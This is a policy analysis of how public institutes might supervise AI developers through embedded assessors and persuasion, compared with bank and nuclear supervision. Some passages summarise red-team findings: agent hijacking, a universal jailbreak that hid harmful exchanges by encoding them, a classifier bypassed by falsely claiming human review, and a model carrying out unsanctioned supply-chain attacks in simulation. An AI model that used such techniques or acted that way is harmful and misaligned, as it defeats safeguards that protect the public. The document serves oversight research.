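| Who pays? | The supervisor, largely from compulsory fees on banks | METR has its own funding; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Apparently the company |
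| Who sets the scope? | The supervisor | Amodei described a broad role; the detailed terms are unclear | OpenAI and each assessor agree it; for Transluce, OpenAI decides on further access | Undefined |
| Who receives the report? | The supervisor and the bank, in full | The public, after any redactions by Anthropic | The public, after redactions; OpenAI's board committee gets Transluce's in full | Undefined, though a board committee should review compliance |
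| Who can end it? | The supervisor, within the law | Anthropic | The pilots expire; OpenAI can decline to renew them | The company, since the pledge is voluntary |

Private assessors disclose more to the public than bank examiners do. A bank's customers normally never read the examiners' reports on it. METR has told the public more about Anthropic than the Federal Reserve usually discloses about a single bank.

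Bank examiners are outsiders who see everything and have the authority to act. Nobody has that role at the AI developers. When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, only Anthropic and METR know the full findings, and METR has no authority. OpenAI's board committee is independent of its managers but still belongs to the organisation under review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions, and assessors cannot secure that influence themselves.

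METR's six-person team at Anthropic is less than half the size of the teams that examine the largest American banks. An AI developer has far fewer employees than such a bank, so six people may be enough to examine a few subjects at a time, but hardly the whole company.

### How a public institute could build on this

The easiest improvement would be for the institute to receive the unredacted reports. This would require one extra clause in each assessor's contract: "The assessor will send its complete report to the institute on the day it sends it to the company." Anthropic justified its November redactions by saying the material could help competitors, and a safety institute is not a competitor. OpenAI and Transluce have yet to settle the details of their next assessment, so early 2027 is a good time to ask for this clause.

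A company that dislikes this could show the assessor less. That would be harder to detect than redaction, because an assessor may never learn about a file it did not see. Anyone negotiating the clause should therefore ask for a list of the requests that the company declined. Confidentiality could also be a problem, particularly in Britain, where the institute would hold sensitive American research in a ministry that is also a customer of the companies. The institute also has to decide in advance how it will respond to bad findings. If it reads in March that a developer's monitoring does not work, and the developer has an accident in June, ministers will have to explain what the government did in the three months between.

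The institute could go further and set the scope of assessments that private assessors carry out. British bank supervisors do this when they commission a skilled person's report. An institute might ask, for example, "On which internal uses of your models did safety filters or monitoring not run in the past six months, who knew, and when did you correct it?" That question would have revealed the eleven-month gap at Anthropic. If METR put the same question to several developers, as it did with a common set of requests in its early 2026 pilot, the institute could compare the answers, much as bank supervisors do in horizontal examinations.

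Without a legal power behind it, however, the question is only a request, and a developer could agree to it and then refuse the access needed to answer it. The assessor would also answer to both the institute and the developer, but only the developer could shut it out, so it might interpret an awkward question narrowly without being told to. Few organisations can do this work. METR works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, and is a partner of the UK institute, so all three could miss a problem that METR overlooks. Holding several developers' secrets also makes a small nonprofit an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed that they had reached nothing sensitive.

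The institute could also place its own staff at the developers, as a draft bill in Congress would provide for. This would come closest to resident examination. Officials could follow a decision from the first test result to the launch and report their full findings to a public body without being subject to anyone else's contract. Placing six people at each of three developers would take 18 people, or up to 18% of the UK institute's technical staff, not counting anyone needed to read their reports.

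The developer could still withdraw those officials' passes the day after a critical finding, and knowing this might make them cautious beforehand. Capture, which worried Woods in banking, would be a risk here too. Rotating the officials every year or two would help, but it would remove people who had just learned how the company works. The developer would probably want to approve each of them, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. The institute should accept checks only for security and conflicts of interest, because a company that can reject individuals without giving a reason will eventually reject the most persistent official.

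Washington might also object to British officials doing this, as it did in September when it wanted to review American models first. The UK institute would therefore do better to start with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and has already promised to exchange information on its frontier models. Two people for six months would be enough for a trial. They should have a written right to choose whom they speak to, because that is the examiner's power that OpenAI's assessors most obviously lack.

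## Getting findings acted on without sanctions

Officials stationed at a developer might find a serious weakness, but they would still have to get the company to fix it. A bank knows that its supervisor can punish it for refusing. Safety institutes have no such power, yet developers have fixed many of the faults that institutes reported, mostly because they wanted them fixed anyway. A finding that would delay a launch would test their willingness to cooperate much more.

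### Repairs after the institutes' tests

The quickest known repair took at most one business day, according to OpenAI. In July 2025 the US institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers told OpenAI immediately, and the company reported the repair that September.

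The UK institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse looked more like supervision. It began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches, with meetings about once a week. The testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. They filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI re-engineered the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. By the end, the institute thought the whole system was substantially stronger. Testers could still defeat it, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

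Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the company's classifiers. Early versions let harmful material through if somebody falsely stated that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The government testers also built a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. Theirs encoded harmful exchanges to hide them. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method. Bank supervisors hope for this kind of response because it fixes the underlying cause as well as the specific problem they found.

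Both accounts come from the companies, which chose the examples and did not say how many reports they had not acted on. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the improvements and describes the US institute as having "assisted" American developers. That word is accurate, because these were technical faults that any company would want to fix. The UK institute had even taken its definition of biological misuse from OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI had already agreed that it would be a failure if the testers succeeded. A developer is much less likely to have agreed in advance that a bonus scheme that rewards early launches is a fault.

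According to a UK government factsheet, the institute's findings also help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". OpenAI's 2026 models give some idea of how much the findings help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in the spring the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI responded with the updated configuration that the institute could not verify.

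The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that it had worked to reproduce and block those specific jailbreaks before the launch, and that the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The institute takes no part in release decisions, so it may never have asked OpenAI to wait. A bank supervisor would still have kept the finding open, because OpenAI had addressed the examples but not the underlying weakness.

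Perhaps no developer could have removed the vulnerability, since by December 2025 UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Still, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A supervisor would want this kind of follow-up, but here the company was checking itself.

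### Why a company might comply unforced

The simplest reason is that the tests are useful and free. Government testers also have knowledge that a company would struggle to hire. Anthropic values their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier, developed with the American nuclear security agency, that the company already uses to detect nuclear misuse of its models. Few private consultants could have told the company which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous.

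Reputation also gives developers a reason to act on findings. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names both institutes among the organisations that have tested its models, and a company that advertises a relationship risks its reputation if the relationship ends badly. The UK institute is also willing to publish unflattering results. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, AISI announced that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

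A company that sells to government, or hopes to, has another reason to avoid a public dispute with it. Anthropic is in this position because it works on GOV.UK with the ministry that houses the UK institute. This motive is plausible but hard to document, and the commercial relationship could also have the opposite effect, since a ministry that relies on a supplier may hesitate to press it.

Finally, companies may cooperate to forestall a law, since answering findings promptly lets them argue that compulsion is unnecessary. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, so British ministers could threaten legislation from the start. That threat has weakened with each year they have not carried it out.

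### Persuasion with something behind it

The best-known theory of how regulators should combine persuasion and punishment is responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to end a long argument over whether companies obey only when threatened or respond to gentle persuasion. In their view, most executives want both to make money and to be responsible, and either motive may prevail on a given day. If a regulator only persuades, companies will exploit it when compliance becomes expensive, but if it mostly punishes, it will insult executives who meant to comply and teach whole industries to resist through their lawyers.

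Their solution was for the regulator to start with persuasion, get tougher only if the company does not cooperate, and forgive it once it does. They drew on the political scientist John Scholz, who had modelled regulation as a repeated game and found that this strategy, known as tit for tat, often gives both sides their best result. They pictured the regulator's measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base. Above it, in ascending order, are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence, and loss of the licence. The regulator should seldom need the upper levels, because companies know about them and settle matters before reaching them.

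Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives some evidence for this from a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers and almost never used them. For example, the central bank could take over a commercial bank, and the broadcasting regulator could close a television station. Yet a consumer group's lawyer described the broadcasting regulator's style as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The study could not establish whether these agencies achieved better results than the others. Braithwaite also warned that one drastic sanction is not enough, because politicians will rarely let a regulator use it and companies know this.

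In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled the model worldwide. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow jailbreak that had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government had relaxed the controls by 30 June. The model returned with extra blocks on some cybersecurity requests. The government had therefore obtained changes over a finding that the company disputed, but customers lost the product for more than two weeks, and a smaller penalty might have achieved as much.

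The institutes have only persuasion, the base of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite's research in nursing homes offers some encouragement, since managers agreed to costly changes surprisingly often even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, however, many answered "because it is the law", and an institute usually has no law to point to. It also cannot rely too heavily on rewarding companies with useful tests. Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rewards and Regulation* that rewards work less well than punishment in regulation because firms tend to treat them as a game. A developer might accept every report that improves its product and dispute the rest.

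The main criticism of responsive regulation concerns its gradual escalation. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) pointed out that a regulator dealing with potentially catastrophic risks may have to begin near the top of the enforcement pyramid, and that competition often influences a company far more than its regulator does. Both points apply strongly to AI. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's network, three months of increasingly stern letters could be too slow, and a developer whose rival launches next week may give them little attention. A regulator with a full set of powers can skip the warnings in such a case and impose sanctions, but an institute has no sanctions to impose.

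### What a company gains by refusing

A simple repeated-game model shows when goodwill might be enough to get a finding acted on. Suppose a company and an institute deal with each other every quarter, and the relationship is worth V per quarter to the company. V includes the free tests, the expertise and the good reputation. One quarter, the institute reports a finding that would be expensive to correct. The company can save G by refusing, but it then loses the relationship from the next quarter onwards.

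Money that arrives later is worth less, so the model multiplies each future quarter's value by a discount factor, d, which lies between 0 and 1. It is lower if the company is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon anyway. The loss from refusing is dV in the next quarter, d²V in the one after, and so on for ever. These amounts add up to dV/(1-d). The company keeps cooperating as long as

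G ≤ dV/(1-d).

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose V is $2 million a quarter and d is 0.95. The relationship's future is then worth 0.95 × $2 million ÷ 0.05, or $38 million. The company will accept a finding that costs it $5 million, or even $30 million. If a finding would delay a launch at a cost of $100 million, the company comes out $62 million ahead by refusing it.

Suppose a public body could fine the company for refusing, and the company puts the chance of a fine at 0.5. The expected fine has to cover the $62 million, so the fine must be at least $124 million. A maximum fine of $10 million would hardly affect the decision. If the company were certain of a fine, $62 million would be enough, so the institute's willingness to act matters as much as the size of the penalty.

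Companies do not calculate like this, and nobody outside a developer knows its V, but the model is useful because it separates the size of a finding from the strength of a relationship. The 2025 repairs show that G was smaller than the value of the relationship for those faults, but not how much larger G could have been.

### The weak threat to leave

The $38 million limit depends on the institute ending the relationship after a refusal, and it has little reason to do so. Leaving would not correct the weakness, and the institute would lose its view of that company's next model, which might be more dangerous. UK AISI acknowledged that the 2025 tests depended on in-depth access from the companies, and nobody else can give the institute the same access to their unreleased models.

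The companies know this too. If a company thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the institute would leave, its expected loss from refusing falls from $38 million to $9.5 million. The institute might find it easier to threaten a two-quarter suspension, but that would cost the company just $3.7 million. Withholding help while continuing to test is also awkward, because most of the help is telling the company about its faults. An institute that kept quiet about a dangerous jailbreak to punish a developer would put the public at risk.

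The GPT-5.6 case fits this account. OpenAI launched the model although the institute expected to find more jailbreaks, and they continued to work together, including on GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both had good reasons to continue, but other developers could reasonably conclude that launching a model with a known type of weakness does not end the relationship.

An institute could in principle stop working with one developer as a warning to the others, but this makes more sense with 50 developers than with three. The UK institute tests closed models from three developers before release, so dropping one would end about a third of that work.

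### Costly findings and legal liability

*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that voluntary cooperation may work in good times but fail when it matters most. Developers currently receive a useful free service. Ritchie notes that even the UK institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos emphasised the model's greater capabilities as much as its risks, so it was not bad publicity. As models become more dangerous, companies may have less incentive to share them, and a warning from the institute could expose a company to claims of negligence.

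Problems may cost more to fix as models become more dangerous. A faulty filter takes an engineer a few days to repair, while a model that attacks outside systems may need months of retraining. The government's expertise might also become more valuable to developers, but for them to keep acting on findings without sanctions, that value would have to grow as fast as the cost of fixing the problems.

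Once a company has received a written warning, an injured customer can argue in court that it knew about the danger and did nothing. This liability risk makes refusing to fix the problem more expensive, but it also gives the company a reason not to let the institute test its models in the first place. If the legal risk reduces the value of the relationship by $500,000 a quarter, V falls to $1.5 million and the limit drops from $38 million to $28.5 million. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to share fewer models, or to ask for findings by telephone.

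Ritchie's critics can reply that reputation and repeated contact raise V. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives at large companies after public scandals and found that they cared deeply about reputation, although the publicity had seldom damaged profits. Repeated contact is valuable because testers who know a system well find subtler faults. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they gain more from continuing work than from single evaluations. In the example, V would have to rise from $2 million to about $5.3 million a quarter before the company would accept the $100 million delay, which is not an absurd figure for a company that sells to banks and governments.

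It may not be enough for a major launch, though. If a new model would earn $50 million a week in profit, the original $38 million would cover a delay of about five days and the higher value of V would cover two weeks, but retraining a model could easily take longer.

The record so far does not settle the dispute. Anthropic withheld models from the UK institute in September 2026, as Ritchie might have predicted, but the White House's wish to review them first explains this better than the cost of any finding does. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, at what it calls significant computing cost, but it did not attribute this to an institute's finding.

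OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, according to the model's system card. This is the best example of a developer accepting a commercial cost on request. But OpenAI did not release the model widely until July at the earliest, and by then every American developer had seen the government take Fable 5 off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected a polite request to work well in those circumstances. The UK institute could not count on the same response, because no British body had done anything comparable.

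Ritchie is probably right about findings that are expensive to act on. Reputation and contact can raise the cost a developer will accept to act on a finding, but a valuable enough launch will still be worth more than that.

### Lowering the cost of saying yes

An institute has more influence over G than over its own lack of sanctions. A weakness costs much less to fix if the developer learns of it early. During training, the repair might cost $5 million, well within the $38 million limit. A week before launch, with advertising booked and customers waiting, the same repair might cost $100 million. Regular contact between releases therefore makes developers more likely to act on findings, even if the institute gains no new powers. The institute can also specify the result it needs and let the developer choose the method. A limited release or an extra monitor may reduce the danger enough at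 a fraction of the cost of a delay.

The institute and the company could also agree on the response before anyone knows the test result. Suppose there is one chance in 20 that a test will produce the $100 million finding. The expected cost of promising to act on it is $5 million, so the company has good reason to promise. If the bad result arrives, the company will regret its promise and break it unless doing so costs at least another $62 million. A non-binding memorandum cannot impose that cost, but a contract could if it set damages high enough and a court would enforce them.

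Where the company still refuses, the institute can involve other people. Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, calls a related idea "networked escalation", and developed it for poor countries whose governments struggle to act alone against powerful corporations. For an AI developer, the steps might be:

1. The institute writes to the head of safety with a date for the repair and a plan to retest.
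2. If the date passes, it writes to the chief executive and asks for reasons.
3. It presents the finding to the board's safety committee, with the company's reasons attached.
4. It informs the regulators and government departments whose work the weakness affects.
5. It publishes the fact that the company has refused, without details that would help an attacker.

Each step makes it a little harder for the company to refuse, and the institute can take it without giving up access. The company could still end access in response, particularly at the last two steps, so the institute should write all five into the access agreement while relations are good. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause may prevent it from telling even a hospital regulator that the model in a hospital's software has a known fault.

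## What happened when supervision by consent was tried elsewhere

Companies in other industries have let an outside body examine them without a law that requires it. Five American investment banks accepted supervision by choice from 2004 to 2008, and by the time the programme closed, all five had failed, been bought or moved to another supervisor. British banks accepted it for decades before 1979, but that system needed a rescue of more than £1 billion and then an act of Parliament. American nuclear power companies still let a private institute, now 47 years old, judge how they manage their plants. This section compares why firms joined, what the supervisor saw, what it could require, what happened under strain, and what replaced it.

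### Investment banks under the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets and broker-dealers, the companies that trade securities for customers and for themselves. By 2004 the biggest broker-dealers belonged to international groups that ran many of their riskier businesses through other subsidiaries. No American authority supervised the parent companies of these groups, because Congress had not authorized anyone to do so.

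The European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002 made this gap a commercial problem. It required an American group to show that a home supervisor oversaw the whole group to a standard equivalent to Europe's. Otherwise the group might have to hold extra capital or set up a separate European holding company. A New York bank with a large London business therefore needed an American supervisor for its parent company, but none existed.

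The SEC volunteered to supervise the banks, and its commissioners voted unanimously in 2004 to create the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, according to *Testimony of William H. Donaldson before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). Donaldson chaired the SEC at the time of the vote. Banks that joined would satisfy the European rule, and their broker-dealers could calculate how much capital they needed with their own mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formulas, as *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2008) explains. Capital is the money that a firm's owners lose before its lenders lose anything, so a bank that holds less of it can earn more for its owners but fails more easily. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

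In return, each bank promised to document its system for controlling risk, report regularly on the finances of the whole group, and let examiners inspect the parent company's books. It also promised to keep enough cash on hand to survive for a year without unsecured loans, and to warn the SEC if its capital fell below an agreed level. No AI developer has promised an institute nearly as much in a published agreement.

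The SEC assigned few people to the work. Three monitors followed each bank, mainly by meeting its risk managers and finance staff. When the programme ended, it had about 21 staff, ten of them monitors (Schapiro 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report*). The Federal Reserve later had 15 to 20 examiners for each of the largest banks. The SEC also never kept anyone at an investment bank full time, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008*.

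### The findings on Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had bet heavily on mortgages. During the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was running out of cash, and lenders stopped lending to it. On 16 March JP Morgan agreed to buy it, with financial support from the Federal Reserve. At a senator's request, the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, then examined how the agency had supervised the bank.

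Bear Stearns met the programme's main numerical standards until it collapsed. The capital and liquidity figures below come from the bank's own reports, and the Inspector General did not recalculate them.

| Measure | What the programme expected | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as a share of assets, weighted by risk | At least 10% | Above 10% throughout |
| Cash and other liquid assets | At least $5 billion | $7.6 billion in May 2007; $21 billion in early March 2008 |
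| Assets for each dollar of capital | No limit | About $33 |
| Survival without loans | One year without unsecured loans | Collapsed in a week, when secured loans stopped too |

The bank held $33 of assets for each dollar of capital, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. The 10% ratio looked healthier because it counted only part of the value of assets that seemed safe. Critics have said that the programme abolished an older limit on borrowing. Donaldson denied this, saying that large broker-dealers had not faced such a limit since the 1970s and that the SEC had never limited borrowing by their parent companies.

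The monitors knew about much of the trouble in advance. They knew Bear Stearns had been buying more mortgage securities for years and had sometimes exceeded its own limits. They also knew its risk managers were short of staff, lacked expertise in mortgages, and sat at the same desk as the traders whose models they were supposed to check. In 2006 they discussed problems at one of the bank's subsidiaries. The finance professor who advised the Inspector General thought these were precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime mortgage crisis less than a year later. Yet the SEC made no effort to limit the bank's concentration in mortgages.

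The SEC also administered the programme poorly. It approved four of the five banks before its inspectors had finished examining them. Inspectors had found that Bear Stearns was not keeping its internal auditors' working papers, and two SEC offices agreed that the bank had to fix this before joining. The SEC admitted it anyway. Nobody verified the bank's later assurance that it had fixed the problem, and nobody inspected the whole firm again before it collapsed.

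The SEC also lost track of its own findings. Monitors recorded them in emails and monthly memoranda, and the agency had no system to show which ones the banks had resolved. When the chairman transferred inspections from one office to another in 2007, the new office assumed the old one would pursue the earlier findings, while the old office thought that was no longer its job. An AI safety institute could easily make the same mistake when the team that tested one model moves on to the next.

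The SEC's staff had detailed reports on Bear Stearns' positions but never discussed appetite for risk with its board or chief executive, or with those of the other four banks. The Inspector General thought such conversations could have shown whether Bear Stearns' directors wanted so many mortgages. The staff might also have learned whether executives were borrowing more to reach revenue targets that determined their pay.

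The Inspector General did not claim that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The SEC division that ran the programme agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. But it attacked the audit, complaining that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or the bank's, and that their expert had spent only three hours with its staff. No existing standards accounted for lenders refusing loans backed by good collateral. The division compared its rules to a ten-foot levee, two feet higher than international standards required, facing a fifteen-foot storm surge.

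### The end of the programme

On the day Bear Stearns fell, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the SEC sent staff to work inside the other four banks. The two agencies designed new tests of whether each bank could survive a similar run. In June, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers failed one of these, while Lehman passed its own test with billions to spare. The supervisors now understood the danger much better, but Lehman had little time left to reduce it.

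Candour remained a problem. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the SEC's former chairman Christopher Cox said that the Federal Reserve had hesitated to share information with the SEC because the banks might become less open if they feared SEC enforcement action. Lehman was already hiding tens of billions of dollars of assets by temporarily moving them off its balance sheet at the end of reporting periods and treating what were effectively loans as sales. The SEC relied on the bank's figures and did not know about these transactions. Schapiro, who succeeded Cox, thought the programme's staff had not been sceptical enough of what Lehman told them.

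Lehman's reported liquid assets fell from $41.5 billion to $1.4 billion during the week of 8 September. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, the day Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which put both under its compulsory supervision. The SEC's programme had no banks left to supervise, and Cox closed it that month.

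Cox gave a broader reason for closing the CSE programme, declaring on 26 September that "voluntary regulation does not work" (Cox, 2008, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*). Banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which Cox thought had weakened the programme's authority. Congress had never given the SEC explicit power to make the parent companies hold capital or limit their borrowing.

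The division's reply to the Inspector General undermines part of this explanation. Its officials said they had always believed they had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. They had also told banks in the past to reduce some concentrated risks. But the Inspector General's expert found no sign that the officials had required Bear Stearns to raise capital, or informally pressed it to, before March 2008.

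Schapiro blamed weak execution more than Cox did, describing the programme as understaffed, badly managed and unclear about its purpose. Its managers preferred not to override a bank's business judgement while the bank met its capital standards. But Schapiro also criticised the programme's design, because it had let banks choose their regulator.

Donaldson argued that the programme had gone to the limit of the SEC's legal authority, and pointed out that banks and insurers under other supervisors had also failed. His defence answers Cox well, since many of those supervisors had the statutory powers that the SEC lacked. It answers Schapiro less well, because the law did not stop the SEC from tracking findings or talking to directors.

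Weak execution probably explains more of what happened at Bear Stearns than the bank's freedom to leave does, but the two are hard to separate. Staff who know that a bank can leave may avoid proposing anything that would make it want to, and there would be no record that they held back. The European rule should have discouraged banks from leaving, but a bank could also satisfy it by moving to the Federal Reserve, as two eventually did for other reasons. The SEC had also granted its main reward, the new way of calculating capital, before it knew what its inspectors would find. An institute with something valuable to offer a developer should withhold it until the developer has fixed the serious problems found in its first review.

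### The Bank of England's informal system

British bank supervision before 1979 depended much more on personal standing. The official in charge of it explained how it worked in March 1975, in *The supervision of the UK banking system* (Blunden, 1975). The Bank of England could not name any law that made it the banks' supervisor, and Parliament had never defined a bank for general purposes. Separate laws recognised firms as banks for dealing in foreign currency, keeping hidden reserves, advertising for deposits, lending money and paying interest before tax. The Bank had had the power to direct banks since 1946 but had never used it.

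The Bank's influence came from what it could offer. It lent to discount houses (firms that dealt in short-term debt) when money was scarce, and it was willing to buy bills that certain merchant banks had guaranteed. Both groups accepted supervision in return. A growing bank could seek further marks of recognition, such as an account at the Bank, and accept closer supervision with each one. When it was ready depended partly on other bankers' opinions of it.

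The Principal of the Discount Office was the central figure in the Bank of England's supervision and had about ten supporting staff in the late 1960s. Senior bankers visited regularly to explain their plans, and Blunden thought they spoke as frankly as they would "in the confession box". The Bank judged a firm above all by the quality and reputation of its managers. *The Bank of England* (2010), a history of the institution, describes how the Bank gathered intelligence on everything from the City's mood to individual behaviour. This was a kind of culture supervision, though without the surveys and psychologists used in the Dutch programme.

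Firms with little recognition had little reason to accept the Bank of England's supervision, so the Bank saw least of the new and ambitious lenders at the edge of the system. The Bank's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions* acknowledges that there was no overall supervision of deposit-taking companies before the crisis. Many of these companies held a certificate under section 123 of the Companies Act 1967, which treated them as banks only for the purposes of the moneylending laws. Some used it to suggest that the government had recognised them as banks in general. A developer can create a similar misunderstanding by advertising that a safety institute tested its model.

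In the early 1970s these "secondary" banks borrowed heavily from other institutions in the wholesale money markets. When the property market collapsed in late 1973, many of the loans they had made became doubtful. Lenders withdrew their money, and because the banks had borrowed so much from one another, one bank's failure could harm firms that had never dealt with it.

The Bank organised a rescue known as the lifeboat, in which it and the large clearing banks (the main high-street banks) lent to firms that had lost their deposits. Support peaked at almost £1.3 billion, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1978). The Worshipful Company of International Bankers, a City of London association, says the clearing banks lent over £1 billion of this, or 40% of their capital and reserves. The Bank's informal authority was enough to persuade banks to risk that much money to protect their competitors'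 depositors, but it had not enabled officials to see the danger in time.

Blunden explained that the Bank had traditionally relied on one discussion a year about each bank's balance sheet. The balance sheet described a single day, sometimes hid more than it showed, and could be badly out of date. In 1974 officials began to collect more detailed figures, usually every quarter, and to discuss them with senior managers. Blunden thought that having this information a year or two earlier might have let them prevent some of the trouble, if they had been wise enough to use it.

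After the crisis, the Bank achieved a lot by persuasion. About 80 deposit-takers that it had never supervised agreed to send in the new figures, though many would probably have refused before. Overseas banks that owned London banks accepted a "moral responsibility" to support them beyond what company law required. The Bank also wrote to every bank in London about its internal controls on currency dealing, which Blunden thought was the first formal intervention of that kind across the whole market. Firms agree to more when they are frightened. AI developers likewise accepted embedded assessors within months of the test incidents of summer 2026, so an institute should have its proposed clauses ready before the next accident.

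Supervision by persuasion still depended on the memory of the crisis. The Banking Act 1979 gave the Bank's supervision a statutory basis and extended it to nearly all deposit-taking institutions, as the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson explained in Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*. Companies now needed the Bank's permission to take deposits from the public, and the Act restricted who could call themselves a bank. It also created a fund to protect depositors.

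The Act gave the Bank authority over every deposit-taker but did not make it any more willing to confront them. It put the most reputable firms in a separate class of "recognised" banks, which the Bank supervised more lightly. One of these, Johnson Matthey Bankers, needed a rescue in 1984 after making bad loans, and Parliament abolished the distinction in 1987. BCCI and Barings later failed. The Bank's critics had lost patience by 1997, when the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, decided to move bank supervision elsewhere. Brown had earlier called the Bank "a soft touch for a crooked bank", according to *When the Bank of England rescued Midland* (Horwood, 2020).

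### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most successful case of supervision by consent followed an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a nuclear reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the problems lay more with people and organisations than with equipment. It urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and enforce them.

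That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the institute, takes its title from the main reason they joined. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against them all, so even well-run companies had good reason to worry about badly run ones.

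INPO's inspectors visit each nuclear plant roughly every two years. A team of about 20 people, including experienced staff on loan from other power companies, usually spends two weeks there. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews, interview people at several levels and look for the causes of recurring mistakes. If workers keep skipping a step in a procedure, for example, the team checks whether supervisors have noticed and whether managers reward speed. Separate reviews examine how the company's headquarters manages its plants.

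The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and the company has to answer with a plan to correct the problems. The next team checks whether the plan worked. INPO also gives each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In the system Rees described, the institute's president showed the chief executives each plant's rating, by name, at their annual meeting. Outsiders did not see the ratings. An executive whose plant was rated poorly had to face peers who knew about the rating and whose own businesses the plant's problems threatened.

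Plant owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own together. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require the owner of a working reactor to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could endanger its right to run its plant.

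INPO's backstop is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. INPO asks companies to do better than the commission's rules require, but does not enforce those rules itself. Companies know that a plant that ignores its peers may soon have to deal with the government instead.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised management privately for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO told the company bluntly that its senior management had not changed enough, and its president and chief executive soon left. Peer pressure became effective only after the regulator had stopped the company from running the plant, much as the theory of responsive regulation would predict.

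INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressurised water inside. Neither INPO nor the commission caught the problem in the years it took to develop. In 2004 INPO published principles for a strong safety culture, asking leaders to show commitment to safety and staff to question what they are doing.

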